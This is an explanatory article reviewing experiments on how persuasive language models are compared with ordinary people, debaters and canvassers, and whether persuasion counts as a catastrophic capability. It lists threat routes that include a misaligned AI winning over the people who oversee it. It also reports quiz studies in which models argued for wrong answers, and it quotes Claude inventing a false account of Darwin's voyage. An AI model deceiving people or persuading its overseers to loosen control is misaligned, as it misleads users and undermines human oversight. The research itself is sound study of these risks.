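# AI persuasion studies and whether persuasive ability is a catastrophic danger

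## What persuasion experiments measure and what "catastrophic" means

AI persuasion studies measure how far language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can change what people believe or do. A model writes a message or holds a conversation, and researchers check whether the reader's opinion has changed. Early systems persuaded people about as well as ordinary humans did. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* that the newest models moved opinion further than champion debaters and professional canvassers did.

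AI companies keep written policies on abilities that could lead to catastrophe, and a leading example is helping someone make a biological weapon. Persuasive skill may belong on the same list, or it may be closer to propaganda and fraud, which do real damage but which societies have long lived with. Which is right depends on what the experiments measure and what counts as a catastrophe under the policies.

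Much of the debate goes back to a social media post by Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. In late October 2023 he wrote that AI would be "capable of superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence", and that this could lead to "some very strange outcomes", as Lee (2023) reported in *ChatGPT chief warns of some 'superhuman' skills AI could develop*. The copy of the post on the University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI* page shows 3.7 million views. Altman did not define "superhuman". It could mean out-persuading the average person, out-persuading the best human specialists, or being able to talk almost anyone into almost anything, and these are very different abilities. The 2026 trials are evidence that models can beat specialists in typed conversation, but not that they can talk almost anyone into almost anything.

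### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

Persuasion means changing what someone believes or does through communication, by fair or unfair means. Manipulation is persuasion that works by deceiving people or exploiting their weaknesses rather than by giving them good reasons. These definitions broadly follow *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024), a paper written mostly at Google DeepMind. It calls the fair kind "rational persuasion", which relies on relevant facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence.

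Their example is a fitness coach. A coach who explains the proven health benefits of exercise is using rational persuasion, while one who shames a client about their body is manipulating them. Deception is manipulation that plants a false belief, as when the coach invents an alarming test result. The coach can shame a client without saying anything false, so checking for lies will miss some manipulation. Threats of violence are coercion rather than persuasion, because persuasion leaves the listener able, at least in theory, to resist.

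The same coach may cite the evidence and shame the client within a minute, and El-Sayed and colleagues concede that the distinction is hard to maintain in practice. Most of the experiments record how much people changed, and a change of mind looks the same on a questionnaire whether good reasons or manipulative tricks produced it. For this reason, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) call their measure of changed beliefs and behaviour "persuasive efficacy" in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, even though manipulation is their subject.

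They also separate two kinds of harm. Manipulation always does "process harm", because it bypasses a person's ability to think a decision through. "Outcome harm" occurs only if the person's belief or behaviour changes in a way that is bad for them. Honest argument can cause outcome harm too. In an example from El-Sayed and colleagues, someone is persuaded by good reasons to give a child a nutritious meal, not knowing that the child is allergic to an ingredient. A policy meant to prevent mass death is mainly about outcomes, so evidence that a model never manipulates would not by itself settle whether its persuasive ability is dangerous.

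Many philosophers hold that manipulation has to be intentional, and *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) explains why this requirement fits AI badly. People generally think of AI systems as lacking intentions, and asking instead whether the designers or deployers wanted to manipulate anyone leaves out manipulation that emerges without anybody wanting it. The definition from El-Sayed and colleagues avoids the problem because it depends on the text a model produces, not on intentions. Text is manipulative if it is likely to change people's minds by exploiting their biases or misrepresenting information, in ways likely to degrade their decision-making.

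### How a typical experiment works

Most of the experiments share one basic design. The version that Hackenburg and colleagues used for political opinions runs as follows.

1. Each participant rates their agreement with a policy statement on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers averaged three such ratings to get one score.
2. A computer assigns each participant at random to a persuader or to the control group. The control group gets no persuasive message. In this case its members chatted with a model about a neutral, non-political topic.
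3. The conversation takes place. Here it was typed and typically lasted about 14 minutes, and the researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was a person or an AI. Other studies replace the conversation with a single written message.
4. Each participant rates the statement again.
5. The researchers compare the average rating in the persuaded group with the average in the control group. The difference is the persuasive effect, given in percentage points.

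Suppose the people who talk to a model start at an average of 50 and finish at 62, while the control group starts at 50 and finishes at 52.

- Change in the persuaded group: 62 − 50 = 12 points
- Change in the control group: 52 − 50 = 2 points
- Persuasive effect: 12 − 2 = 10 points

The control group's answers changed even though nobody tried to persuade it. People answer slightly differently when asked a question a second time, and some may guess what the researchers hope to see. Without a control group, a study would attribute all 12 points to the model. Random assignment makes the subtraction fair because it leaves the two groups alike on average in everything except the conversation. In published studies, researchers usually calculate this difference with a statistical model that also adjusts for each person's starting attitude and for the issue.

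Good studies are also preregistered, meaning the researchers publicly file their hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting data. This makes it harder to try several analyses and report the most impressive one.

A 10-point effect is an average change in attitude, not the percentage of people the model converted. If everyone in a group starts at 30 and moves up by 10, they all finish at 40, still opposed, and the model has converted nobody. If everyone starts at 45, the same shift takes them to 55, and the model has converted the whole group. An average of 10 points could also come from one person in five moving by 50 points while the others don't move.

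The two measures can give very different impressions of the same result. In the first two studies by Hackenburg and colleagues, the average effect of the AI was about 14 points. Among participants who initially opposed the statement, just under half (48%) supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24–34% for the various groups of human persuaders. The 48% is less dramatic than it sounds because it covers only the initial opponents, no control group result has been subtracted from it, and a small step across the middle of the scale counts as much as a complete reversal.

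### Questions to ask of any persuasion study

The results depend on who takes part. Participants are often paid volunteers from online survey panels who have agreed to read what a stranger writes to them. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that people who would not opt into such a conversation may respond differently. Akbulut and colleagues ran nine studies with 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. They found significant differences between the countries and warn that results from one region may not hold in another.

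Studies also differ in what they compare the model with. A comparison with a control group shows whether the model persuades at all, while a comparison with human persuaders shows whether it persuades better than they do. Those humans may be anyone from random volunteers to world champions. Control groups differ too. In Hackenburg and colleagues, the control group had a neutral chat. In Akbulut and colleagues, it read information cards that the researchers had picked to favour one option, so its members were already under some persuasion, and the measured effect is only what talking to the model adds to the cards. A smaller effect from that design would not mean a weaker model, so effects from different papers cannot simply be ranked.

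How long the effect lasted is a question many studies cannot answer, because they take the second rating minutes after the conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues went back to their participants five to ten months later. Among those who answered again, the effect of the AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. That is still detectable, which is some evidence that people had not just been telling the researchers what they wanted to hear. But most of the change had gone. (The researchers had not preregistered this follow-up.)

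Finally, some studies measure whether persuasion changes what people do. Participants lose nothing by moving a slider on a rating scale, so some researchers add a task involving money. Hackenburg and colleagues let participants donate part of a £1 bonus to charity, and Akbulut and colleagues asked people first to commit to an action in principle and then to commit money. These tasks are better tests than a rating, but much less is at stake than in a vote or a decision about life savings. Akbulut and colleagues point out that researchers cannot defensibly cause real harm to the people they study, so no experiment of this kind will ever observe a catastrophe directly. Anyone who argues from these results to catastrophe has to supply the remaining steps through reasoning or other evidence.

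### What makes a capability "catastrophic"

The clearest figures come from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, April 2025), which the company uses to decide whether a model needs special safeguards. It applies to "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. Here, a catastrophic capability is one that could lead to harm on that scale, and for which the policy therefore requires safeguards before release. OpenAI has since begun to rewrite the framework, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

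Size is only one of five criteria. For OpenAI to track a capability under the framework, the risk must be:

- plausible, with an identifiable chain of causes from the model to the harm;
- measurable, with tests that closely track the potential for harm;
- severe, by the definition above;
- new, in that nobody could bring about the same result at the same scale or cost with the tools of about 2021;
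- "instantaneous or irremediable", meaning that people feel the harm at once or have no feasible way to put it right.

OpenAI counts biological weapons as meeting all five. A model reaches the framework's "High" level if it meaningfully helps someone with only basic technical training create a known biological or chemical threat. It reaches "Critical" if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one, or can make a biological threat from start to finish without human intervention. OpenAI estimates that spreading the ability to create such a new threat could cause millions of deaths, with few safeguards available to society.

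OpenAI must have adequate safeguards in place before it releases a model at the High level, and while it is still developing a model at the Critical level. In September 2026, it announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model was the first to reach Critical, because it could find and exploit security flaws in well-protected computer systems. OpenAI had already paused work on Astra in August, when it suspected the model had reached that level. Adding persuasion to the list would mean accepting that it, too, could delay a release.

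The criterion on timing and repair is one of the main things that separates catastrophes from ordinary harms to society. A wave of AI-run fraud that took $1,000 from each of 200 million people would cause $200 billion in losses, which is severe harm by OpenAI's figure. But the money would be taken one victim at a time, so banks, police and the company running the model would have a chance to notice the pattern, block it and recover some of the losses. A released pathogen may allow no comparable response. Propaganda is usually more like the fraud, because it spreads across many people over many months, others can answer it, and misled voters can change their minds.

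That contrast does not always hold. If deception decides an election, voters can correct the result at the next one, but only if the winner still holds it. Akbulut and colleagues also raise the possibility that low-level harm to individuals adds up to large-scale harm to a society. The threshold for catastrophic harm can also change. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with Californian and European law, covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident, including risks from harmful manipulation. In 2025, OpenAI had judged that persuasion did not fit the criteria of its own stricter policy. Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its safety framework that same year to address harm "at severe scale".

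People who regard persuasion as a possible catastrophic capability have several routes in mind:

- A misaligned AI, one that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend, could win over the people whose job is to check and control it.
- A government, company or faction that controls the most persuasive models could gain so much influence that nobody is able to hold it to account.
- Influence operations, which are covert, organised attempts to sway public opinion, often through fake accounts, could grow large enough to undermine elections or other democratic institutions.
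- Criminals could run scams on a scale that the supply of human workers used to limit.
- A model carrying out a cyberattack could talk employees into giving it access.
- Chatbots in conversation with hundreds of millions of people could shift the beliefs of whole populations without anyone having planned it, a danger close to the "accidental AI persuasion" that, according to Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025), now worries Altman more than an intentional takeover.

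## Experiments comparing AI with ordinary people

Most comparisons between AI and human persuaders have used ordinary people, usually recruited from Prolific or a similar online survey panel. In the first experiments, these people and a language model wrote short messages for strangers to read, and the two were about equally persuasive. In later experiments, persuaders talked with listeners in a live chat, and the AI was more persuasive than the humans under some conditions and about as persuasive under others.

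### Written messages

In *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, Bai, Voelkel and colleagues (2025) tested OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on 4,829 Americans. They ran their three preregistered experiments in November and December 2022, around the time ChatGPT was released.

In the first experiment, researchers asked the model and a group of human writers for messages of about 200 words in favour of banning smoking in public places, and collected 50 from each. They accepted only human writers who already supported the ban, and promised $100 to the most persuasive one. The control group read something irrelevant, such as a short history of skiing. Some participants read an AI message that another person had picked as the best of five. The second experiment repeated this with a ban on assault weapons, and the third tested AI messages alone on four other policies. The persuasive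 effects, in percentage points, were as follows:

| Policy | AI message | Human message | AI message picked by a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public smoking ban | 3.6 | 3.4 | 5.0 |
| Assault weapons ban | 1.8 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Carbon tax, child tax credit, parental leave or voter registration | 3.2 | not tested | not tested |

Neither the AI messages nor the human ones were clearly more persuasive. The AI messages did 0.3 points better on smoking and 0.5 points worse on guns, and both gaps could easily be chance. On smoking, the margin of error allows a true gap of up to about 2 points in either direction, which matters because the whole effect was under 4 points. The experiment rules out a large advantage for either side, but not a modest one.

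In the second experiment, about 94% of those who read an AI message thought a human had written it. Still, readers judged that the AI messages came from better informed, more logical and less angry writers, and that the human messages came from writers more inclined to tell stories. The two kinds of message may have worked by different means, though they were about as persuasive as each other.

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published a larger comparison in April 2024 under the title *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models*. It chose questions on which few people have firm opinions, such as ethical guidelines for space exploration, and turned them into 56 claims. Three people wrote an argument of about 250 words for each claim, with a bonus for the most persuasive author. Five Claude models wrote arguments for the same claims. Readers rated their support for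 a claim from 1 to 7 before and after reading one argument, and 3,832 people took part.

The human arguments scored highest, but their lead over Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's most capable model, was too small to be statistically significant. Anthropic also found that each generation of its models scored higher than the one before, among both its small and its large models. This trend suggested that the next models would overtake the human writers, which made it more important than the near-tie for anyone worried about future risks.

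The Opus score probably understates how persuasive the model could be, because Anthropic averaged it over four different instructions. One asked for logical reasoning, and another allowed the model to invent facts, statistics and sources. The instruction that allowed invention produced the most persuasive arguments overall, and an unscrupulous persuader would use only that one.

The control condition was also weaker than the one Bai and colleagues used. Anthropic showed people arguments against indisputable facts, such as the freezing point of water, and found that they barely changed their answers. But people are much surer about the freezing point of water than about the ethics of space exploration, so this result is weak evidence of how far their answers on ethical questions would drift without any argument. This casts doubt on the absolute size of the effects, though less on the comparison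 between Claude and the human writers, since any drift would affect both.

### Live debates with GPT-4

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had people debate in real time against an opponent who could answer their objections, which a written message cannot do. Between December 2023 and April 2024 they recruited 900 Americans through Prolific and ran 600 debates, some between two people and some between a person and OpenAI's GPT-4. A computer assigned the topic, such as whether students should wear school uniforms, and the side each participant would argue. Debaters had four minutes for an opening statement, three for a rebuttal and three for a conclusion. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

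In half of the conditions, the opponent, whether human or GPT-4, also received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. The researchers told GPT-4 to use this information to choose arguments that would work on that person.

Salvi and colleagues reported their results as odds, the chance that an event happens divided by the chance that it does not. Here the event is a participant ending the debate above a given level of agreement with the opponent. Each row of the table compares one kind of opponent with a human opponent who had no personal data about the participant.

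| Opponent | Change in the odds | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with personal data | +81% | +26% to +161% |
| GPT-4 without personal data | +22% | −16% to +77% |
| Human with personal data | −16% | −42% to +23% |

If a participant who debates a human has a 30% chance of ending up in agreement, an 81% rise in the odds increases that chance to about 44%, so it does not mean that 81% more people changed their minds.

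- Odds after debating a human: 0.30 ÷ 0.70 = 0.43
- Odds after debating GPT-4 with personal data: 0.43 × 1.81 = 0.78
- Chance of agreement: 0.78 ÷ 1.78 = 44%

The chance rises from 30% to 44%, a substantial but less startling gain. Salvi and colleagues also express this result another way, reporting that GPT-4 with personal data was more persuasive than a human 64.4% of the time, leaving out ties.

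Without personal data, GPT-4 was not clearly more persuasive than the human debaters. The confidence interval runs from slightly less persuasive to a good deal more persuasive, so the result is weak evidence that the two were equally persuasive. The experiment had only 50 debates for each of the 12 combinations of opponent, data and topic, which was too few to tell whether they differed.

The paper originally also attributed the advantage to personalisation, because GPT-4 with personal data appeared to do significantly better than GPT-4 without it (P = 0.04). In an *Author Correction* (September 2026), Salvi and colleagues corrected a calculation error, changing the figure to P = 0.07 with a confidence interval from −3% to +128%, and conceded that the comparison cannot establish a benefit from personalisation. GPT-4 still beat ordinary people when it had personal data about its opponents,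 but it is unclear whether the data were the reason. Larger experiments have since found that personalisation adds less than other ways of making a model persuasive.

Participants also had to argue for a side themselves, which tended to harden their opinions in favour of that side in every condition except GPT-4 with personal data. The experiment therefore measured how well each opponent counteracted the effect of participants' own arguing. It had no control group that skipped the debate, so it could not measure a persuasive effect of the kind that Bai and colleagues reported. In a simpler analysis in the same paper, GPT-4 with personal data led a human opponent by 0.36 points on the five-point scale, equivalent to about 9 points on a scale of 0 to 100.

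Participants recognised GPT-4 as an AI about three times out of four, but in this experiment that did not protect them from being persuaded. Their views shifted further towards those of opponents they believed to be AI, although the experiment does not show whether the belief came before the shift. Some may have found it easier to concede to a machine, and others may have guessed "AI" because the arguments were good.

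### A quiz with right and wrong answers

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) tested persuasion with a quiz. Each question had two possible answers, and the researchers used an answer key to tell whether the persuader had helped or harmed the quiz-taker. They could not have judged this from a change of opinion on a topic like school uniforms, which has no answer key. The most accurate quiz-takers won £10 bonuses, twice the basic fee, which gave them a reason to answer correctly rather than just agree with the persuader.

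The main experiment was preregistered and ran in February 2025 with 1,242 Americans. Of these, 180 took the quiz alone, 354 took it while chatting with a human persuader and 354 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each of the ten questions, a computer secretly assigned the persuader to argue for either the right answer or a wrong one. Quiz-takers knew only that their partner might be a person or an AI and that its advice "may or may not be helpful". The human persuaders were paid participants too, and the 50 most successful also won £10.

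Some questions were ordinary trivia. Others offered a true answer and an invented one, such as the Incan civilisation and the non-existent "Shiamesh". A third group consisted of short-term forecasts, such as whether New York would be warmer in two weeks. Nobody yet knew the answers to these, so the persuaders relied on recent trends. Leaving the forecasts out did not change the main result. The table shows the percentage of questions that quiz-takers answered correctly.

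| Persuader | Arguing for the right answer | Arguing for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| None (quiz taken alone) | 70% | 70% |
| Human | 78% | 62% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82% | 55% |

Claude raised quiz-takers' accuracy more than the human persuaders did when it argued for correct answers. Its arguments for wrong answers lowered accuracy by 15 percentage points, about twice as much as the humans' did, but people still got most of those questions right.

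In one exchange, the quiz-taker had to decide whether Charles Darwin made his scientific voyage on a ship called the Beagle, which he did. Claude replied that Darwin had sailed on HMS Endeavour, that the Beagle was Captain Cook's ship, and that it remembered studying this in a history of science class. A human persuader with the same task said that the ship was called the Terrier, after the boat builder's favourite breed of dog.

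#### When the AI had an advantage

An earlier title of the paper stated without qualification that language models are more persuasive than paid humans. The 2026 revision added "when" to the title, a qualification that the results justify.

Claude's lead over humans was larger and much more robust when it argued for wrong answers. Quiz-takers followed it to wrong answers 46% of the time, compared with 35% for human persuaders. For right answers, the figures were 89% and 85%. Part of the reason is that people who got 70% right on their own could gain only 30 points but lose 70. When the researchers removed the 12 easiest questions, Claude's lead on right answers was no longer statistically significant, while its lead on wrong answers stayed at about 10 points.

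A second experiment, with 559 people, used DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model. The model led the human persuaders by about 3 points overall, which was not significant. Its lead was also not significant when it argued for right answers, but it was when it argued for wrong ones, at 35% against 28%. This is weaker evidence than the Claude result because the second experiment had no human persuaders of its own. The researchers instead compared DeepSeek with the humans from the first experiment, using only the types of question that both included. They had not randomly assigned participants between the two experiments, so some other difference between the groups could account for a gap of this size.

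The advantage also shrank as the quiz went on. Claude was about 13 points ahead of the human persuaders on the first question and lost roughly one point with each further question, which would leave it about 4 points ahead by the tenth. DeepSeek started about 7 points ahead and lost nearly all of its lead. The human persuaders' results held steady. Both models became less persuasive mainly when they argued for wrong answers, which suggests that quiz-takers were noticing when they were being misled. After quiz-takers had confidently rejected one of Claude's false arguments, they followed Claude 61% of the time, down from 73%. Rejecting a human's false argument made no significant difference to how often they followed that person afterwards.

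That is mildly reassuring, because an AI loses some of its influence when people catch it lying. But these models had to argue for the wrong answer about half the time, on questions where the quiz-taker often knew better, and the instructions had already warned quiz-takers to be suspicious. A deceiver that could choose when to lie could tell the truth on nearly everything and lie only on the one question that mattered, a strategy the quiz did not test.

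The models lied when asked, and Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that current safeguards are inadequate. I put less weight on it because the prompt described a role-playing game with a consenting partner in which lying was "part of the fun", and that description was broadly accurate.

#### Confident language as an explanation

Liu and colleagues think that part of Claude's advantage came from sounding certain. People tend to treat confidence as a sign of knowledge, which psychologists call the confidence heuristic. Both models used more "maximizers", such as "absolutely", "completely" and "totally", than the human persuaders did. The humans used hedging words such as "maybe" and "probably" about 40% more often than the models.

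The researchers tested this idea with mediation analysis, a statistical method that estimates how much of a difference passes through an intermediate factor. Persuaders who used more maximizers won more compliance, and this accounted for about 1.4 points of Claude's roughly 8-point advantage. When all five language features were included in the analysis, only maximizers had a significant effect of their own. Hedging did not predict whether people complied.

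Confident wording may therefore explain somewhat less than a fifth of the gap. That figure is uncertain because the analysis was not preregistered and counted words regardless of context. The maximizers could also merely correlate with some other feature of the models' writing. DeepSeek used them more often than Claude but was less persuasive, so they can't be the main reason the models are persuasive.

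Claude may also have been more persuasive because it wrote more, about 70 words per question compared with 14 for the human persuaders. Word count, when analyzed alone, appeared to explain much of Claude's lead, but the estimate was unstable and lost its statistical significance when the other features were added. In the GPT-4 debates, the human opponents wrote more than the model because Salvi and colleagues had limited it to one or two sentences per stage. A model can evidently do well without writing at length.

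### An average over seven studies

*A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined results available up to May 2025. It included only experiments that directly compared AI with human persuaders and reported enough statistics to use. Seven studies met these criteria, with 17,422 participants and 12 comparisons between them. They include the policy messages, the GPT-4 debates and the quiz with Claude described above, so the meta-analysis adds little independent evidence.

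Across the experiments, AI and humans did not differ significantly in persuasiveness on average. The average difference, measured as Hedges' g, was 0.02 in favour of AI, with a confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.09. Hedges' g divides the difference between two groups by the typical spread of scores within them, so that results from different scales can be combined. In an experiment where individual ratings had a standard deviation of 25 points, a g of 0.02 would be a difference of half a point.

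An average of zero can come from twelve ties or from wins and losses that cancel out, so this figure does not prove that AI and people are equally persuasive. Hölbling and colleagues estimate that about 76% of the variation between the results reflects real differences between the experiments rather than chance. Seven of the twelve comparisons, for example, used a single written message, while five used a conversation. Five relied on GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, which were already old when the paper came out. Some measured changes in attitude, the quiz measured whether people followed advice, and two recorded only how effective readers thought a message was, not whether it changed their minds.

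With so few results, it is hard to tell which of these differences mattered. Tested separately, the AI model, the format and the subject each made no significant difference. When Hölbling and colleagues combined all three in one statistical model, it accounted for 82% of the variation between studies, and it estimated that conversations were much more persuasive than single messages. But it also ranked GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 above GPT-4, which is hard to believe. As Hölbling and colleagues warn, an analysis with five adjustable terms can fit almost any pattern in twelve results, including accidental ones.

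The well-designed experiment in which AI was most persuasive is more informative about the danger than the average of all the experiments. The average would describe the threat from someone who picked a model and a format at random, but a propagandist or a fraudster would look for the combination that works best.

### What crowd workers can and cannot show

Crowd workers are in some respects easy to beat. The persuaders in the quiz earned £5 for about half an hour's work, and roughly one in seven won the bonus. With two to three minutes per question, they typed 14 words. Many would presumably have done better with more time, more money at stake or a subject they cared about. Salvi and colleagues raise a similar worry about their human debaters, who had to absorb an opponent's personal data and use it under time pressure. GPT-4 could read the same data almost instantly. That speed is an advantage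 for AI in live chat, but this kind of experiment can't separate it from an advantage in argument.

Human persuaders may also be weaker because they don't believe what they are saying. When sides are assigned at random, about half of them argue against their own opinion. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), an experiment in which a human or a language model argued for answers to questions, this happened in 48% of trials. Some evidence suggests that this matters less than one might expect. When Salvi and colleagues looked only at opponents who agreed with the side they were defending, GPT-4 with personal data still had a significant lead, though few debates remained and the margin of error was very wide. In the study by Bai and colleagues, every human writer sincerely supported the policy, yet the AI messages did about as well.

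Live experiments with crowd workers have practical problems too. Two strangers have to be online at the same time and stay online. In the experiment on consistently wrong assistants, anyone who had waited three minutes without finding a human partner went to the AI instead, and these people made up 47% of the AI group. They may differ from the people who found a partner quickly, which weakens the random assignment. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026), which compared paid human persuaders with OpenAI's o3 model, collected 413 rounds of a persuasion game, but only 184 were usable. In most of the discarded rounds, the person to be persuaded did not start with the choice that was best for them under the rules, so they may not have understood the game. Some workers also use chatbots to write for them. Salvi and colleagues discarded 20 debates that showed signs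 of AI use or plagiarism, but they can only have caught the obvious cases.

Ordinary people are still a useful comparison. Much of the world's persuasion comes from people with no special talent for it, including volunteers who argue online and low-paid staff who follow a script. If a model matches them, an organisation that wants a lot of such persuasion no longer has to recruit anyone. The experiments on written persuasion had found models that did so by the end of 2022. Routes to catastrophe that depend on the quantity of persuasion, such as mass fraud and large influence operations, therefore do not require a superhuman persuader.

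An average lead of a few points over people who typed 14 words is weak evidence about whether an AI could, in a single conversation, persuade a particular person who is on guard, such as an engineer whose job is to keep an AI system under control. A harder test would compare AI with people who are good at persuasion and have a strong reason to win, like the debaters and canvassers whom Hackenburg and colleagues recruited.

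## Experiments comparing AI with debaters and professional canvassers

In 2019, before ChatGPT existed, IBM's Project Debater faced the expert debater Harish Natarajan at a San Francisco showcase, after 15 minutes of preparation. The system did respectably in tests on 80 topics, but Noam Slonim, who worked on it, said it was still "somewhat inferior on average" to expert humans, according to Scientific American's *AI Can Now Debate with Humans and Sometimes Convince Them, Too*.

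Language models later did about as well as human debaters. In *This House Debates AI*, researchers entered Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 100 debates against 20 experienced debaters. Five people judged each debate from an anonymous transcript. The model had a win rate of 51.2% and ranked sixth out of 21 on average score. But the judges scored debating skill, and a judge can award a debate to someone without changing their mind about the subject.

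Hackenburg and colleagues directly measured how much people changed their minds. They ran four preregistered experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. They published the results in June 2026 and revised them in November. Most of the team works at the University of Oxford or the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models.

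### How the trial was set up

Participants came from Prolific and earned about £12 an hour. The researchers opened their chat platform for four hours at a time, with human persuaders logged in. The software randomly assigned each arriving participant to a human, an AI or the control group's neutral chat with GPT-4o. Conversations could last up to ten turns. Participants could leave after the second turn, but the typical conversation about policy lasted seven. In the policy experiments, people could return for up to five sessions, each on a different issue.

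The first three experiments used ten British policy proposals, including keeping the monarchy, legalising assisted suicide, banning social media for under-16s, raising the state pension age and returning historic objects such as the Parthenon Marbles. Each proposal included a drawback. For instance, the one on immigration called for letting more people in despite the pressure on public services. Many people already have opinions on these subjects, which makes them a harder test than the obscure questions Anthropic chose for its 2024 comparison.

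The researchers used six models over the course of the trial: Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6, GPT-4o, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4.20. For the policy issues, they told the models to persuade by supplying information, the strategy that had worked best in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025).

The human persuaders came from four groups:

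- The random laypeople were ordinary Prolific workers.
- The tournament winners were roughly the top tenth of 1,154 Prolific workers, who had competed over three weeks and 9,475 conversations.
- The elite debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. Four were world champions and 11 were continental champions.
- The professional canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

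The humans in the experiments with crowd workers may not have been trying hard. In these experiments, the researchers paid for effort and preparation. The "coached debaters" in the table are 43 elite debaters who returned for the second experiment, and their hours include those from the first.

| Persuaders | Number | Hourly pay | Advance notice | Paid preparation | Live practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
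| Random laypeople | 132 | £12 | none | none | none |
| Tournament winners | 87 | £24 | 4 days | none | 3 hours |
| Elite debaters | 56 | £30 | 21 days | 8 hours | 1.5 hours |
| Coached debaters | 43 | £30 | about 6 weeks | 16 hours | 7 hours |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | £140 | 7 days | none | none |

The best random laypeople won £10. Every other group competed for four prizes of between £250 and £1,000. Tournament winners and debaters also earned a bonus for each conversation, equal to £15 multiplied by their effectiveness relative to the AI, so someone half as persuasive would earn £7.50. Elite debaters' bonuses averaged about £8.50. The researchers also let the elite debaters vote on which proposals they expected to argue most persuasively, then used those proposals for everyone.

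### The AI's lead over each group

The AI's persuasive effect on policy opinions was about 13 points, and every human group fell well short of it.

| Persuaders | Persuasive effect (points) | AI's lead (points) | 95% confidence interval for the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 | 6.7 to 9.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 | 4.3 to 7.5 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 | 4.1 to 7.1 |
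| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 | 3.1 to 6.1 |

The elite debaters were 3.6 points more persuasive than random laypeople, and the AI was 4.6 points more persuasive than the debaters. These estimates are far more precise than those from the GPT-4 debates.

The canvassers were no more persuasive than gifted amateurs, despite their experience and by far the highest pay. But canvassers normally speak to people, and this group had no practice in the typed format, while the tournament winners had each completed 13 typed conversations. The canvassers' score may therefore reflect the format more than their skill. The debaters are a stronger comparison because they had done the research and chosen what to argue about, although competitive debating is also spoken.

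The AI was ahead on all ten issues, by 3.0 to 9.6 points. Its lead was statistically significant in 46 of 49 subgroups defined by demographic, political and psychological traits. The lead was larger among people who initially disagreed with the proposal, at 8.7 points for someone a quarter of the way up the range of starting opinions and 3.7 for someone three quarters of the way up. Part of that difference may arise because people who already agree have less room to move, since someone who starts at 90 can rise by only 10 points. However, the pattern is consistent with the conversion rates among initial opponents, which were 48% for the AI and 24–34% for the human groups.

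#### Whether any individual beat the AI

Group averages could hide a few exceptionally persuasive people, so Hackenburg and colleagues estimated a separate effect for each of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments. The largest was 9.9 points, for a coached debater, compared with 13.9 points for the AI in those experiments.

The method behind these estimates is conservative. Persuaders averaged between 8 and 25 conversations each, depending on the group, which is few enough for luck to matter. The statistical model therefore pulls every estimate towards the average for the person's group. This makes it less likely that luck will be mistaken for skill, but it also understates real differences in skill. When the researchers removed this adjustment, three of the 318 estimates looked significantly better than the AI. (Estimates outnumber people because returning debaters have two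 each, one from before coaching and one from after.) If every persuader had been exactly as good as the AI, chance alone would have produced about 16 such results.

The data show no sign of a person who could beat these models in a typed chat, though a sample of 275 is too small to settle whether such a person exists. The researchers put the odds below one in a thousand for a new recruit from any of these groups, but that estimate assumes that persuasive talent follows a bell curve.

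### Coaching the debaters

In board games, human players have improved by studying the AI systems that beat them. Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether persuaders could do the same by giving the 43 returning debaters a coaching tool for two four-hour sessions. The debaters could talk with the AI and read its instructions. They could also review their old transcripts, see how much each conversation had persuaded the other person, and look up what the AI would have written at any point.

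The debaters did change their style. Their messages became 19% longer, and they made about 54% more fact-checkable claims per conversation, meaning statements that someone could check as true or false. Their persuasive effect rose by 1.0 point, which was not statistically significant. The confidence interval runs from −0.5 to +2.5, so coaching may have helped a little. Measured against the AI's performance in the same experiment, the gap went from 6.0 points before coaching to 4.1 after it. (The 6.0 differs from the 4.6 in the table because the table uses the AI's average over three experiments.)

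One reason for the small gain is that the debaters still made far fewer claims than the AI, which averaged about 37 per conversation. Their 54% increase meant about 1.6 extra claims, which implies that they went from roughly three per conversation to between four and five.

### Holding the AI to human speed

An elite debater typically replied with 54 words after about 95 seconds, while the AI typically replied with 294 words in less than a second. Over seven replies, that comes to about 2,060 words from the AI and 380 from the debater.

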